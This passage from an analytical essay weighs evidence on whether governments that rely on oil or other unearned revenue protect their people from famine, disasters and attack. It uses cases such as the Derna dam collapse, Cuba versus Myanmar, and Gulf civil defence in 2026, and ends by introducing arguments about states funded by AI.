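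Botswana held regular elections and had a fairly free press, so its success fits Sen's thesis. But the same party won every national election from independence until 2024, and in the 1980s it had little reason to fear defeat. It did rely heavily on rural voters, who were the most exposed to drought. Botswana was also peaceful, had only about a million people, and had good road and rail links to South African food markets. Diamond revenue let the government pay for relief without raising taxes on people in the towns, just as food aid does in Plümper and Neumayer's theory.

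The oil-rich Gulf monarchies have also avoided famine for decades. But they can afford to import most of their food, and their people can afford to buy it, so this is weak evidence about how their rulers would treat starving people.

### Few famines, many wars and uncertain death counts

Famine statistics cannot yet separate the effect of where a government gets its revenue from the effects of poverty and war. Only five famines in Plümper and Neumayer's data killed 100,000 people or more: one in Bangladesh, one in Ethiopia, one in Mozambique and two in Sudan. None of the four governments depended on oil revenue at the time, as Sudan did not start exporting oil until 1999. All four African famines occurred during civil wars.

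The famines that IPC analysts have confirmed in the past fifteen years also occurred during armed conflicts: Somalia in 2011, South Sudan in 2017, Sudan in 2024 and Gaza in 2025. In wars like these, people may starve because a government neglects them, deliberately blocks their food or doesn't control the territory where they live. A death count alone doesn't show which of these causes was responsible.

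Death counts are uncertain enough to change the comparison between democracies and autocracies. For Bangladesh in 1974, estimates range from the government's figure of 26,000 to the 1.5 million that Plümper and Neumayer used. If the true number was 500,000, the average deadly famine in an autocracy killed about 43,500 people, almost exactly the same as in a democracy. This comparison uses only raw averages, without the adjustments in their main analysis.

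Plümper and Neumayer tested how sensitive their main results were to bad data by randomly changing about 15% of the death counts by up to half and repeating the analysis 1,000 times. The results held up well. But half is a small error in famine research. The highest death estimate for Malawi is more than a hundred times the lowest, and even for Ethiopia's heavily studied famine of 1983–85, estimates range from 590,000 to a million.

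Some errors in famine records may make autocracies look better than they are. The World Peace Foundation notes that authorities obstruct or manipulate the collection of hunger data in almost every country where famine warning systems operate. A government that can censor newspapers can usually also keep researchers out of starving villages, so famines missing from the record are more likely to have happened under censorship than under a free press.

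## What death tolls from earthquakes, storms and floods show

Governments can cause a famine by seizing grain, but they can't cause an earthquake. Seismologists can also measure an earthquake's shaking independently of its death toll. If two equally strong earthquakes hit equally crowded cities and one kills a hundred times as many people, most of the difference must come from buildings, warnings and rescue services, which governments influence.

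Few disasters are similar enough to compare directly. In December 2003, earthquakes of about magnitude 6.6 struck Bam in Iran and San Simeon in California within four days of each other. The Iranian earthquake killed at least 26,000 people and the Californian one killed two. Iran's government relied heavily on oil and enforced its building code poorly, but Bam was also a city of mud-brick houses almost on top of the fault, while few people lived near the Californian earthquake. Researchers therefore compare large numbers of disasters and adjust for how many people were in danger.

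Disaster databases also tend to make careless governments look better by comparison, because many list an event only if it caused enough harm, such as ten deaths. Suppose two countries each have ten equally strong storms. In the careless country, every storm kills 30 people. In the careful one, eight storms kill nobody and two kill 20 people each, an average of four deaths per storm. The database leaves out the eight storms that killed nobody, so the careful country's average appears to be 20.

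### Income and building codes

In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), Matthew Kahn compared 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but far fewer deaths. Countries with a GDP per person below $2,000 typically lost 9.4 people per million each year, compared with 1.8 in countries above $14,000. *Role of income and government responsiveness in reducing the death toll*, a study of floods in Indian states, cites David Strömberg's similar estimate that developed countries had 70% fewer disaster deaths than low-income ones. Oil states probably get some of this benefit even if their governments prepare very little, because richer families live in stronger houses and own cars they can escape in.

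Kahn also found fewer deaths in democracies and in countries with better institutions. Building codes help explain why institutions matter. A code makes every new house more expensive right away but saves lives only if an earthquake comes, and a builder can often bribe an inspector to ignore violations.

*Earthquake propensity and the politics of mortality prevention* (Keefer, Neumayer and Plumper, 2010) studied earthquake deaths from 1960 to 2005 and found that an earthquake of a given strength killed fewer people in countries where strong earthquakes are common. Governments there have more reason to enforce building codes because the codes are more likely to be needed.

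But rich countries responded to the danger more than poor ones, older democracies more than young ones, and honest governments more than corrupt ones. Among autocracies, those with highly institutionalised ruling parties responded more than the rest. Such a party expects to outlast its leader, so it has a reason to prepare for an earthquake that may come after the leader has gone. This applies Olson's argument about long horizons to a party instead of a bandit. The Gulf monarchies have no ruling parties, but a royal family may plan as far ahead as a party does.

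An institutionalised party does not guarantee safe buildings. China's Communist Party had ruled for almost sixty years when an earthquake struck Sichuan province in 2008 and left about 87,000 people dead or missing. They included more than 5,000 schoolchildren, many of whom died when badly built schools collapsed. The authorities later jailed a man who had tried to investigate the collapses.

### War and corruption

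The most detailed recent evidence is on floods. In *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding* (2025), Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues analysed 2,225 floods between 2000 and 2018, counting a flood once for each country it hit. They used satellite maps to estimate how many people lived in each flooded area, and adjusted for the flood's severity and duration, the terrain, and local and national living standards.

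Political conditions made only a modest difference to the death toll of a typical flood but a large difference to the chance of an exceptionally deadly one. Vesco and colleagues fitted a model to floods from 2000 to 2014 and used it to predict deaths in 311 later floods. They then repeated the prediction as if every country had New Zealand's democracy, institutions and peace. The predicted average fell 48%, from 92.6 deaths per flood to 48.3. When they changed only one of their six political indicators at a time, the reduction ranged from 4% to 48%.

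The percentages are more informative than the numbers of deaths. Floods in the later period killed on average a tenth as many people as those in the earlier one, so a model fitted to the earlier floods probably predicts too many deaths. A single extreme event can also distort an average, as one cyclone that killed 138,000 people would add 72 deaths to the average of the 1,914 floods in the earlier period. But the main findings still held when Vesco and colleagues left out extreme cases.

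Recent armed conflict predicted flood deaths better than any other political factor, including every measure of democracy. War destroys roads and drives away engineers and nurses who would otherwise help. Since oil helps cause wars in poorer countries, it could make disasters deadlier in this way too, whether or not the government still needed taxpayers.

The evidence on corruption is weaker than *Corruption Kills* (Cevik and Jalles, 2023) suggests. The paper's main estimate implies that each one-point rise on a corruption scale from 0 to 6 increases disaster deaths per person by about 2%, so moving from one end of the scale to the other would increase them by about 13%. Yet the paper says the gap between the least and most corrupt countries implies a sixfold difference in deaths. It describes a sample of 135 countries from 1980 to 2020, but its main regressions include only 88 to 117 of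 them.

Even 13% may be too low, because Cevik and Jalles compared each country with its own past. That comparison misses the deaths corruption causes in a country that has always been corrupt. An earlier study of 75 countries, which they cite, also linked corruption to earthquake deaths. Cevik and Jalles found no statistically significant effect of democratic accountability.

### The missing test of oil revenue

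None of these researchers measured what share of a government's revenue came from oil or minerals, and no published study appears to isolate the effect of that share on disaster deaths. The closest is *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021), which adds tax revenue to the usual explanations. It reports that countries that rely more on income taxes are better at reducing the harm from disasters.

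The revenue motive predicts this result, but there is another plausible explanation. To collect income tax, a government needs honest officials and good records of where people live and work, which also help it inspect buildings and organise evacuations. A low income tax share is also an unreliable sign of oil wealth, since poor countries without oil often rely on customs duties and sales taxes instead.

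A better test would follow the same countries through changes in the world oil price, as some of the research on child mortality does, and compare deaths from equally severe disasters. But too few countries have both a lot of oil and strong earthquakes, as Iran and Algeria do, to produce reliable statistics. Kuwait and Nigeria, for example, have a lot of oil but rarely have strong earthquakes.

On the evidence above, oil probably has only a small effect on disaster deaths through corruption. If oil made a country a full point more corrupt, Cevik and Jalles's main estimate would imply only 2% more disaster deaths.

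### Foreign aid and preparation

Foreign aid, another kind of rent, is the nearest substitute for oil revenue in this research. In *Aid, Natural Disasters and the Samaritan's Dilemma*, Raschky and Schwindt (2009) studied how foreign aid was related to deaths from major storms, floods and earthquakes between 1980 and 2002.

The dilemma in the title comes from the economist James Buchanan. A donor wants to help a country whether or not it has prepared for disaster, but would prefer it to prepare. The recipient knows that help will come anyway, so it can avoid the cost of preparing. Both would behave differently if the donor could credibly threaten to withhold help, but few donors could carry out that threat while people were dying. After Hurricane Mitch killed about 5,600 people in Honduras in 1998, annual development aid to the country rose from $361 million in 1997 to $1.7 billion in 1999.

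In the model that Raschky and Schwindt use, the chance that people and property survive a disaster is

q = τY + αT

where τ (tau) is the rate of a tax that pays for protection, Y is income, T is past aid and α (alpha) is the share of aid that improves protection. Some aid does this indirectly, for example by paying for roads that people can use to escape.

Suppose a government's own spending gives people a 90% chance of surviving a disaster, and aid adds 20 percentage points. If the government reduces its own contribution from 90 points to 70, people are as safe as before, and the government has used the aid to cut taxes. But if it also expects foreigners to pay for relief, it may cut its contribution further, to 60 points. The chance of survival then falls to 80%, so twice as many people die.

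For storms, Raschky and Schwindt found that this loss of preparation outweighed the protection aid provided. Their results for floods and earthquakes were mixed. They used death tolls as a stand-in for preparation, which they could not observe directly. Donors also give more to places where disasters have killed many people, so aid may partly reflect danger rather than cause neglect.

Only part of this reasoning applies to oil. Like aid, oil income can replace taxes, but it does not increase because a cyclone has struck. It may even fall when the government most needs it, if wells or ports are damaged. A government with few foreign allies has still more reason to prepare, because it cannot count on outside help. Oil revenue therefore probably discourages preparation less than the evidence on aid would suggest.

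### The dams above Derna

Two dams above Derna, a city of about 120,000 people in eastern Libya, collapsed during Storm Daniel on the night of 10–11 September 2023. It was one of the deadliest dam failures on record. Libya's government had traditionally received about 90% of its revenue from oil and gas, according to *Climate Change, Conflict, and Corruption* (Said and Aly, 2023).

A Yugoslav company built the dams in the 1970s, mainly to protect the city from floods. The World Bank's *Breaking Point* (2026), written with UNESCO, Dutch agencies and the International Commission on Large Dams, describes problems almost from the start. By 1985 both dams were sinking much more than engineers had expected. During a flood in 1986, about 13 cubic metres of water a second leaked through the foundations of the larger dam, Abu Mansour. The water was whitish, which suggested it was carrying away material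 from inside the dam. By 2004 the middle of the dam's crest had sunk 1.2 metres.

A government study found cracks in 1998. Between 2002 and 2004, consultants concluded that both dams were under stress and that the original designers had underestimated floods. They recommended extra spillways, which let floodwater pass a dam safely, and proposed raising Abu Mansour by 6.5 metres and strengthening its core with cement.

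Libya hired a Turkish company, Arsel, to do the repairs. Gazzini (2023), in *When the Dams in Libya Burst*, reports that Arsel signed a contract in 2008 but did not start until 2010, a delay that an official blamed on late payments. The company had finished just over a fifth of the work when the uprising against Muammar Gaddafi began in 2011 and its staff left.

Thieves then took Arsel's equipment. The government signed a new contract in 2014, but by then Islamic State had taken over Derna. When the commander Khalifa Haftar gained control of the city in 2018, Libya had two rival governments. Arsel's contract was with the one in Tripoli, which Turkey supported and Haftar opposed.

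Even then, lack of money was not the main obstacle. Libya's audit bureau reported in 2021 that officials had failed to maintain the dams, although the government had set aside more than $2 million for the work in 2012 and 2013. That year the Tripoli government also created a $335 million fund to rebuild Derna and Benghazi, but political disputes held it up.

Storm Daniel probably dropped 150 to 300 millimetres of rain on the valley. Derna averages about 1.5 millimetres in all of September. The designers meant the dams to withstand a once-in-a-thousand-years flood, but they had only about twenty years of records. The World Bank report estimates that rain like Daniel's occurs once every 200 to 500 years. Water poured over both dams and washed them away. The second collapse sent perhaps 7,000 cubic metres of water a second towards Derna, whose channel could carry 1,000.

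The death toll is still uncertain. The World Bank report gives more than 4,000 deaths and more than 10,000 people missing as of January 2024. *Libyan officials face jail in Derna flood disaster probe* (Ben Mbarek, 2024) puts the confirmed toll at 4,540, while Gazzini cites an estimate of 20,000. In June 2026, Alwasat News reported that Libya's commission for missing persons had identified another 27 bodies from their DNA.

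In July 2024 a court in Derna sentenced 12 officials responsible for water resources and dam maintenance to between 9 and 27 years in prison and acquitted four others. The country's most powerful politicians and commanders were not among them, as Said and Aly had predicted.

### Could repairs have saved Derna?

The World Bank report concludes that the recommended repairs would probably not have prevented the collapse. But in a comment left in the published text, a reviewer writes that this claim "feels quite speculative" and that nobody seems to have modelled the flood with the repairs in place. The figures for Abu Mansour show why the reviewer had doubts.

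| Flow at Abu Mansour | Cubic metres per second |
|---|---:|
| Spillway capacity as built | 170 |
| Capacity with the recommended second spillway | 600 |
| Inflow in the World Bank report's model, with 140 mm of rain in a day | about 520 |
| Capacity needed that night, according to Libya's water ministry | 1,200 |

The larger spillway might have handled the water if the rainfall was close to the lowest estimate. If the ministry was right, that spillway could have handled only half the water, although a taller dam would have held some of the rest. Neither spillway would have stopped the leaks under the dam.

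A working evacuation plan could have saved many people even though the dams failed. Derna had no emergency plan for a dam failure and no effective warning system. The mayor told Gazzini that the city had ordered people to leave three low-lying neighbourhoods but that few did. Officials had mostly worried about waves from the sea, and many residents distrusted the security forces after years of fighting. The head of the World Meteorological Organization said that a properly functioning weather service could have prevented most of the deaths.

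### Oil, war or bad design

Civil war is the best explanation for the failure to repair the dams after 2011, but not for the 25 years between the 1986 flood and the uprising, when Libya had an Islamist insurgency in the 1990s but no civil war. Low oil prices and international sanctions limited the government's budget for part of that time. Payments for the dams were still late in 2008, though, when the sanctions had ended and oil had reached a record price of more than $140 a barrel.

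Gaddafi's government could build large waterworks when it wanted to. It spent at least $20 billion on the Great Man-Made River, a network of pipelines that brings groundwater from the Sahara to the coast. Equatorial Guinea's rulers similarly paid for new buildings while neglecting routine services. Derna was also an early centre of opposition to Gaddafi, so his government may have given its safety a lower priority.

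Poor design contributed too, but countries that don't rely on oil revenue also build bad dams and floodwalls. In 2005, badly designed floodwalls collapsed in New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina, which killed more than 1,300 people in the United States, a rich, tax-funded democracy.

A selfish ruler who relied on taxes might not have repaired Derna's dams either. The storm caused about $1.65 billion of damage and economic losses in Libya. If a flood like this has between a 1-in-500 and a 1-in-200 chance each year, repairs that prevented all the harm would save an average of $3.3 million to $8.3 million a year. A ruler who collected a fifth of that in tax would gain $0.7 million to $1.7 million a year. Ben Mbarek reports an alleged repair contract worth about $11 million, which the ruler would take roughly 7 to 17 years to recover.

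Olson's bandit might have accepted that if he expected to rule for long enough. A smaller flood might also have destroyed such weak dams, which would make repairs more valuable. But the revenue motive was modest, because it depended on lost output, not on the value of people's lives to themselves and their families.

Saudi Arabia shows that an oil state can neglect flood protection even when it is not in a civil war. In November 2009 a few hours of heavy rain flooded Jeddah, the country's second-largest city, and killed more than 120 people. Much of the city had no storm drains, and officials had let people build in dry river valleys. King Abdullah ordered an inquiry, and courts later convicted officials of corruption. But drainage was still inadequate in January 2011, when floods killed about ten more people.

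Oman did better under a similar system of government. When Cyclone Gonu approached in June 2007, the authorities evacuated more than 20,000 people. About 50 people died, although Gonu was the strongest cyclone recorded in the Arabian Sea until then. The government later opened a national early warning centre. Cyclone Shaheen killed about a dozen people in Oman in 2021, after making landfall on a populated coast north-west of the capital.

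### Cuba and Myanmar

Two autocracies handled tropical storms very differently in 2008. Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar's Irrawaddy delta in May and left about 138,000 people dead or missing. In September, a powerful hurricane, Ike, crossed Cuba and killed seven. The Cuban authorities had evacuated about 2.6 million people, nearly a quarter of the population.

Cuba built its system after Hurricane Flora killed more than 1,000 people there in 1963. Neighbourhood committees keep track of who will need help to leave because they are old, ill or pregnant. The government holds a national exercise before each hurricane season and sends state-owned buses to collect people. The committees also watch for dissidents, so the government's spending on control already covers much of the cost of organising an evacuation. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, oil-funded rulers may fear anything that helps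 people organise, but Cuba's ruling party has less reason to fear the committees because it runs them.

Myanmar's junta had far less warning capacity, but it knew a storm was coming. Indian forecasters said they had alerted it about two days before Nargis arrived. State media carried warnings, but the government did not organise a large evacuation. It then kept out many foreign aid workers for weeks and went ahead with a constitutional referendum in most of the country eight days after the storm hit.

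*Peace and good institutions save lives from floods* (Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues, 2025) argues that the government neglected ethnic minorities in the delta to weaken its political opponents. That neglect may explain some of the suffering after the storm, but most of the victims drowned during it, before any relief could have reached them. The failure to warn and evacuate people therefore mattered more than the obstruction of aid.

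Myanmar's junta had money for better preparation. It was earning roughly $2 billion a year from natural gas exports, mostly to Thailand. The economist Sean Turnell calculated that the junta used an official exchange rate to record this income at less than a hundredth of its real value, which kept nearly all of it out of the public budget. Cuba also had unearned income, from cheap Venezuelan oil, but it devoted far more of its capacity to protecting people.

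Geography accounts for part of the difference. Ike crossed an island with plenty of higher ground, while Nargis pushed the sea far across a flat, crowded delta. Bangladesh is more comparable to Myanmar. In November 2007, six months before Nargis, Cyclone Sidr struck Bangladesh's low-lying coast and killed around 4,000 people. A cyclone in 1991 had killed about 140,000. Between the two storms, Bangladesh had built many more shelters, largely with donors' money, and expanded a network of volunteers who carried warnings from house to house.

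Vesco and colleagues credit Bangladesh's progress to capable and accountable institutions. The evidence is stronger for capability than for accountability. An unelected, military-backed government was in charge when Cyclone Sidr struck, and V-Dem classed Bangladesh as an electoral autocracy in 2020, when it evacuated millions of people before Cyclone Amphan. Elected governments had helped build the cyclone protection system, but it kept working when voters had little or no control over the government.

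Cuba's record also fits the finding about earthquakes in autocracies with institutionalised parties. Its Communist Party had branches throughout the country and had governed for decades, while Myanmar's generals ruled without a party. Comparing two countries can't prove that parties made the difference, but a party with members in every district is well placed to find people and persuade or force them to leave.

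### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American disaster spending with presidential election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Their findings weaken the argument that democracies will prepare well because voters can punish governments that fail to protect them.

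Suppose a president can spend $100 million on either disaster preparation or disaster relief. Preparation would prevent $1.5 billion of damage, mostly after the president has left office. Relief would win votes at the next election. A president who thinks only about winning will choose relief, even though voters would be much better off with preparation.

This makes it harder to attribute the lower death tolls in democracies to elections alone. A free press that exposes bad construction and courts that punish bribery may save lives even if few people base their votes on these issues. Such institutions take time to develop, which may be why Keefer and colleagues found that young democracies responded less to earthquake risk than old ones.

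Elections can also give politicians a reason to overlook unsafe buildings. In May 2018, about six weeks before national elections, Turkey's parliament let owners legalise unlicensed buildings by paying a fee. Millions of people applied, and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan later boasted of the policy at campaign rallies. In February 2023 earthquakes killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey, many of them in buildings that did not meet the building code. Erdoğan promised to rebuild quickly and won re-election that May. Turkey's government is funded mainly by taxes, but the amnesty fees also brought in billions of lira, so revenue was another reason to overlook unsafe buildings.

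## What civil defence and food stockpiles show

Civil defence is what a government does at home to limit deaths in an attack, such as building shelters, sounding warnings, evacuating people and storing food and water. Civil defence is a good test of the manpower motive, because a state that expects to keep fighting or producing after an attack will need surviving soldiers and workers.

### Soviet and American plans for nuclear war

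Under Soviet plans in the 1970s, workers at essential factories would move just outside the cities in a crisis and commute back for their shifts, while people without essential jobs would go farther away and stay there. CIA analysts estimated in 1978 that the Soviet Union had blast shelters for about 110,000 leaders and officials, nearly all of those it wanted to protect. It could shelter at least 10 to 20% of city dwellers, including essential workers, and everyone else's survival depended on leaving in time.

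The CIA's *Civil Defense Overview Report Summary* estimated that copying the Soviet programme in the United States would cost about $2 billion a year, or roughly $9 per American. Three quarters of that would pay for staff. The US government was then spending about $100 million a year on civil defence.

The Soviet programme would probably not have saved many people. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, published in 1979 by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, cites a 1978 US government study which found that blast shelters might reduce deaths by 20%, but that the United States could cancel this gain by aiming more weapons at cities. Evacuation might limit deaths to between 25 and 35 million, or about 50 million if the United States targeted the evacuees. Many survivors would have had no working economy to support them, so even a state that saved its workers might not have been able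 to use their labour.

The United States depended on taxpayers and voters but did less to protect them. In 1961 President John F. Kennedy persuaded Congress to spend about $200 million on finding, marking and stocking basements and similar spaces as public shelters. These shelters offered some protection from fallout but little from blast, and many were in city centres, close to likely targets.

Geist (2019) uses American, Russian and Ukrainian archives in *Armageddon Insurance* and concludes that both superpowers mostly failed to prepare their societies for nuclear war. Geist attributes their policies largely to power struggles between institutions pursuing their own interests. This is a problem for any model that assumes a single calculating ruler, because a state that needs its workers may still leave them exposed if no powerful ministry gains from protecting them.

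### Albania's bunkers and China's tunnels

Albania's communist government built far more bunkers per person than either superpower, but mostly for fighting. By 1983 it had built about 173,000, or one for every 16 people. A typical bunker was a concrete dome with room for one or two people and a slit to fire through. Albania's ruler, Enver Hoxha, expected an invasion and trained much of the adult population to resist it. The prefabricated bunkers alone cost an estimated 2% of national output. The bunkers fit the manpower motive in its narrowest form, since they protected people only while those people were useful as soldiers.

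China dug tunnels to shelter civilians. After Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in March 1969, Mao told the country to dig tunnels deep and store grain everywhere. In Beijing, more than 300,000 people, including schoolchildren, dug a network of passages over the next decade, largely by hand. This cost the government little money because it paid few of the diggers. Most of the tunnels were shallow, so they might have protected people from fallout or ordinary bombs, but not from a nearby nuclear explosion.

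China had 800 million people, so a shortage of manpower can hardly explain this effort. Mao had reason to fear a Soviet attack, and the digging probably also helped him keep the population mobilised. When China's leaders thought an attack was imminent in October 1969, most of them left Beijing without evacuating the city's other residents.

### Shelter for everyone in Switzerland and Finland

Switzerland has about nine million shelter places for about nine million residents. A law from the 1960s requires a place for every resident, and owners of new homes must build shelters or pay towards public ones. According to Swissinfo, building, maintaining and dismantling shelters cost 167 million francs in 2006, or about 22 francs per resident, and homeowners paid roughly three quarters of it.

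Finland has about 4.8 million shelter places for 5.6 million people. They are mostly in the basements of larger buildings, and the buildings' owners pay for them. The owners use many of the shelters as storerooms or sports halls in peacetime, but must be able to clear them within 72 hours.

Both countries have conscript armies, so the need for manpower may have contributed. But they also shelter pensioners, who will neither fight nor work. Voters' influence explains this better, as does making builders pay. A government can require a shelter in every new block of flats without spending from its own budget, because the cost is included in the price of the flats.

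Neither the Swiss nor the Finnish shelter system has faced a modern war. During a large exercise in 1987 at Lucerne's Sonnenberg road tunnel, which was supposed to shelter 20,000 people, the Swiss could not fully close one of the blast doors. Finnish shelters would be little use in a surprise attack if they were still filled with stored bicycles.

### Missiles over the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies had much less ready when Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. Within days, Bahrain's government said it had prepared 33 shelters and would test its sirens (Khaleej Times, *Bahrain prepares 33 shelters for emergencies, plans to test warning sirens*, 2025). The government then asked residents to turn on alerts in a government phone app. Kuwait's education ministry prepared 90 shelters (The Times Kuwait, *‘Education’ readies 90 shelters and emergency plans amid regional tensions*). Kuwait's main government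 office complex had room for about 900 people (Saudi Gazette, *Kuwait activates emergency plan, prepares shelters after US strike on Iran*, 2025).

On 23 June Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, a base in Qatar that American forces use. Iran had signalled the attack in advance and nobody died, so it hardly tested civil defence. Bahrain sounded its sirens and told people to go to the nearest safe place. In September an Israeli air strike on Hamas officials in Doha killed six people, with no public warning.

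The six Gulf monarchies faced a much harder test from 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and Iran retaliated against all six. By 10 April, Iran had fired 1,221 drones and missiles at Kuwait alone, according to Arab Times (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) counted only 11 civilian deaths across the Gulf by 16 March. The UAE said it had intercepted more than 90% of attacks.

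Air defence therefore probably saved many more people than shelters did. An interceptor that protects a refinery or a palace also protects the workers living beside it, even if the ruler has no interest in them. But when interceptors run short, commanders choose which places to defend.

Warning systems worked better in some countries than in others. Bahrain had tested its phone alerts twice in the weeks before the war, after finding in 2025 that its sirens were not loud enough, according to ORF Middle East's *Beyond Interceptors*. Kuwait used different siren tones for different dangers. The UAE had to explain its alerts to residents during the war, and Saudi Arabia reportedly started testing phone alerts almost two weeks after the attacks began.

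Public shelter remained scarce. Bahrain had 33 shelters in March 2026, the same number as in June 2025, and had opened 13 of them, according to The Daily Tribune's *Civil Defence Handles 90 Emergency Reports*. Gulf Daily News reported that ten were housing more than 2,600 people. At that average, all 33 would have held about 8,600 people, or roughly half a percent of the population. The shelters provided beds, food and medical care, and seem to have served more as places to stay after leaving a dangerous home than as protection from a direct hit. In early March the Embassy of Japan in Bahrain warned that some might be full or temporarily closed.

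The high-rises where many people live were also poor shelters. The German Marshall Fund's *The End of the Gulf's Gilded Age?* points out that a nearby interception can shatter their glass walls, and that their designers did not plan for rapid evacuation under attack.

The attacks resumed after a ceasefire collapsed in July. In October, the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, hit Riyadh's airport with missiles and killed at least 12 people, according to Ynet's *Saudi crown prince shuttles between bunker-equipped palaces* (2026).

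### Migrant workers under fire

At least ten of the 11 civilians killed by mid-March were foreigners. This is weak evidence that governments protected citizens and neglected migrants, because foreigners make up more than 90% of Dubai's roughly four million residents, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If 90% of the people exposed were foreigners, at least ten of 11 people killed would be foreigners about 70% of the time by chance alone. Foreigners are a smaller share of the population in Saudi Arabia and Bahrain, but they do most of the outdoor work there.

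Migrants got some protection. Some of the 38 migrant workers interviewed for Human Rights Watch's *Gulf Countries* (2026) said air defences and warnings had protected their lives. Two injured workers said they had received adequate treatment. But a labour coalition cited in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *MENA* said migrants lacked access to information and shelters. ORF Middle East found that some warning systems did not account for people without reliable smartphone access, and that the UAE sent its alerts mainly in Arabic and English, although it could add other languages.

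Work also kept migrants exposed to the attacks. A delivery worker in Qatar told Human Rights Watch that he could log out of his app when he felt unsafe, but that his contract required 12 hours of work and at least ten deliveries a day. Gulf governments needed people like him to keep supplying food and water during the attacks. A state that needs workers can therefore keep them in danger as well as protect them. Similarly, the Soviet plan would have sent factory workers back into cities that might be bombed.

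### Food and water reserves

Gulf governments have done more to secure food and water, because they import most of their food and rely heavily on desalination plants. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt blockaded Qatar. Saudi Arabia closed Qatar's only land border, through which about 40% of its food had come. Turkey and Iran sent supplies, and a Qatari company flew in thousands of dairy cows. Qatar, which had imported most of its milk, soon produced about as much as it drank.

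The Qatari government also built a storage complex at Hamad Port, with a planned capacity of two years' rice, sugar and cooking oil for three million people, roughly the whole population including migrants. Qatar does not regularly publish how much food it holds, so actual stocks may be lower. For comparison, Finland aims to keep at least six months' supply of grain.

Water is more urgent, because people can live for weeks without food but only days without water. Qatar's prime minister said in 2025 that an earlier simulation had shown the country would run out of drinking water within three days if an attack on Iran's nuclear sites contaminated the Gulf. Qatar has since built reservoirs designed to hold seven days' supply, which it started before the blockade. They cost about $4 billion, or around $1,300 per resident.

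The UAE stores about 26 million cubic metres of desalinated water underground at Liwa, which officials say could supply a million people for 90 days. It would last the country's roughly 11 million residents about eight days.

These reserves are strong evidence that rulers funded by oil and gas will sometimes pay a lot to protect everybody. The rulers had selfish reasons. If the water supply failed, citizens, officials and gas workers would all go thirsty within days, and a water main that supplies a minister's neighbourhood usually supplies other people too.

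Food is easier to distribute unequally, and people who have lost their wages can go hungry even when their country's warehouses are full. During the 2026 attacks, the UAE said its reserves would last for extended periods but gave no quantities, according to Arab News' *Iran fires missiles at Gulf Arab states, killing 1 in Abu Dhabi*. Yet migrants in four Gulf countries told Human Rights Watch that food prices had risen, with some doubling or tripling. They mostly bought from corner shops, which officials watched less closely than large markets, and an unemployed Bangladeshi in Bahrain said he sometimes did not have enough to eat.

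### Bunkers for leaders

Dictatorships and democracies have both built bunkers for their leaders. Hoxha had one with more than 100 rooms outside Tirana for himself and his government. The United States secretly built one for the whole of Congress under a hotel in West Virginia, while offering most voters at best a basement marked as a shelter. A leadership bunker alone is therefore weak evidence that a government does not care about its people, especially since a country under attack needs somebody to run it.

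Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, moved between palaces with bunkers during the Houthi attacks in October 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Ynet. Residents of Riyadh had to find shelter where they could.

Rich Gulf residents are buying protection too. The Belarusian news site Charter 97 (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one American company had about five clients planning shelters for villas at $2 million to $5 million each. A second company was planning six private shelters in the UAE, where it had previously built about one every five years. A safe room would add only about $50,000 to the cost of a new house, but even that is far more than most migrants can afford. If wealthy families can protect themselves, they have less reason to press for public shelters.

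Iraq shows that an oil-funded autocracy may build shelters for both its leaders and the public. During its war with Iran in the 1980s, it built a luxurious bunker under one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and dozens of public shelters in Baghdad, though the public shelters could hold only a small part of the city's population. But a shelter designed for one kind of attack may be deadly in another. In February 1991 two American bombs pierced the Amiriyah public shelter and killed more than 400 civilians. American officials said they had thought it was a military command post.

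### The effect of threat

Where a government gets its revenue does not predict how much public shelter it provides. The figures below are approximate, and the one for Bahrain is an extrapolation from the ten shelters in use in March 2026.

| Place | Main source of government revenue | Can voters remove the government? | Shelter places per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Switzerland | Taxes | Yes | 100 |
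| Finland | Taxes | Yes | 86 |
| Norway | Taxes, with substantial oil income | Yes | 45 |
| Soviet cities, 1978 | State-owned industry | No | at least 10 to 20 |
| Germany | Taxes | Yes | 0.6 |
| Bahrain, 2026 | Oil | No | 0.5 |

Germany has about 480,000 public shelter places for 84 million people, and officials say none of its shelters is ready for immediate use. Its government depends on both taxpayers and voters, yet it provides hardly more public shelter per person than Bahrain.

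The threat of attack explains the timing of these programmes better than oil income does. Norway required shelters in many new buildings until 1998, almost three decades after it found oil. It had oil income both when it dropped the rule, after the Soviet threat had gone, and when its government proposed bringing it back in 2025, with Russia at war in Ukraine.

Finland has a long border with Russia, while most Gulf cities had seen few attacks before 2026 and relied on American protection, so even a Gulf government that cared deeply about its residents might have built few shelters. ORF Middle East expects Gulf states to build bomb shelters quickly now. The locations of the new shelters will be better evidence of whom these governments want to protect than the shelters they had before the war, especially if they build in citizens' suburbs but not beside migrants' dormitories.

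## Whether the record carries over to states funded by AI

No government yet gets most of its revenue from AI systems or the firms that own them. Writers who fear such a state argue from both theory and the record of oil states, and they sometimes get that record wrong.

### The argument that AI would make people unnecessary

The best-known version, *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), argues that governments and large companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in money through taxes or profits and can remove them from power through votes or a credible threat of revolt. If AI can do almost any job better and more cheaply than a person, governments will collect their taxes from AI companies and the firms that use their products, and spending on people would bring in no extra revenue. Drago and Laine expect this to be worse than the resource curse, because oil states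 still need people in their armies and ministries, and AI could do that work too.

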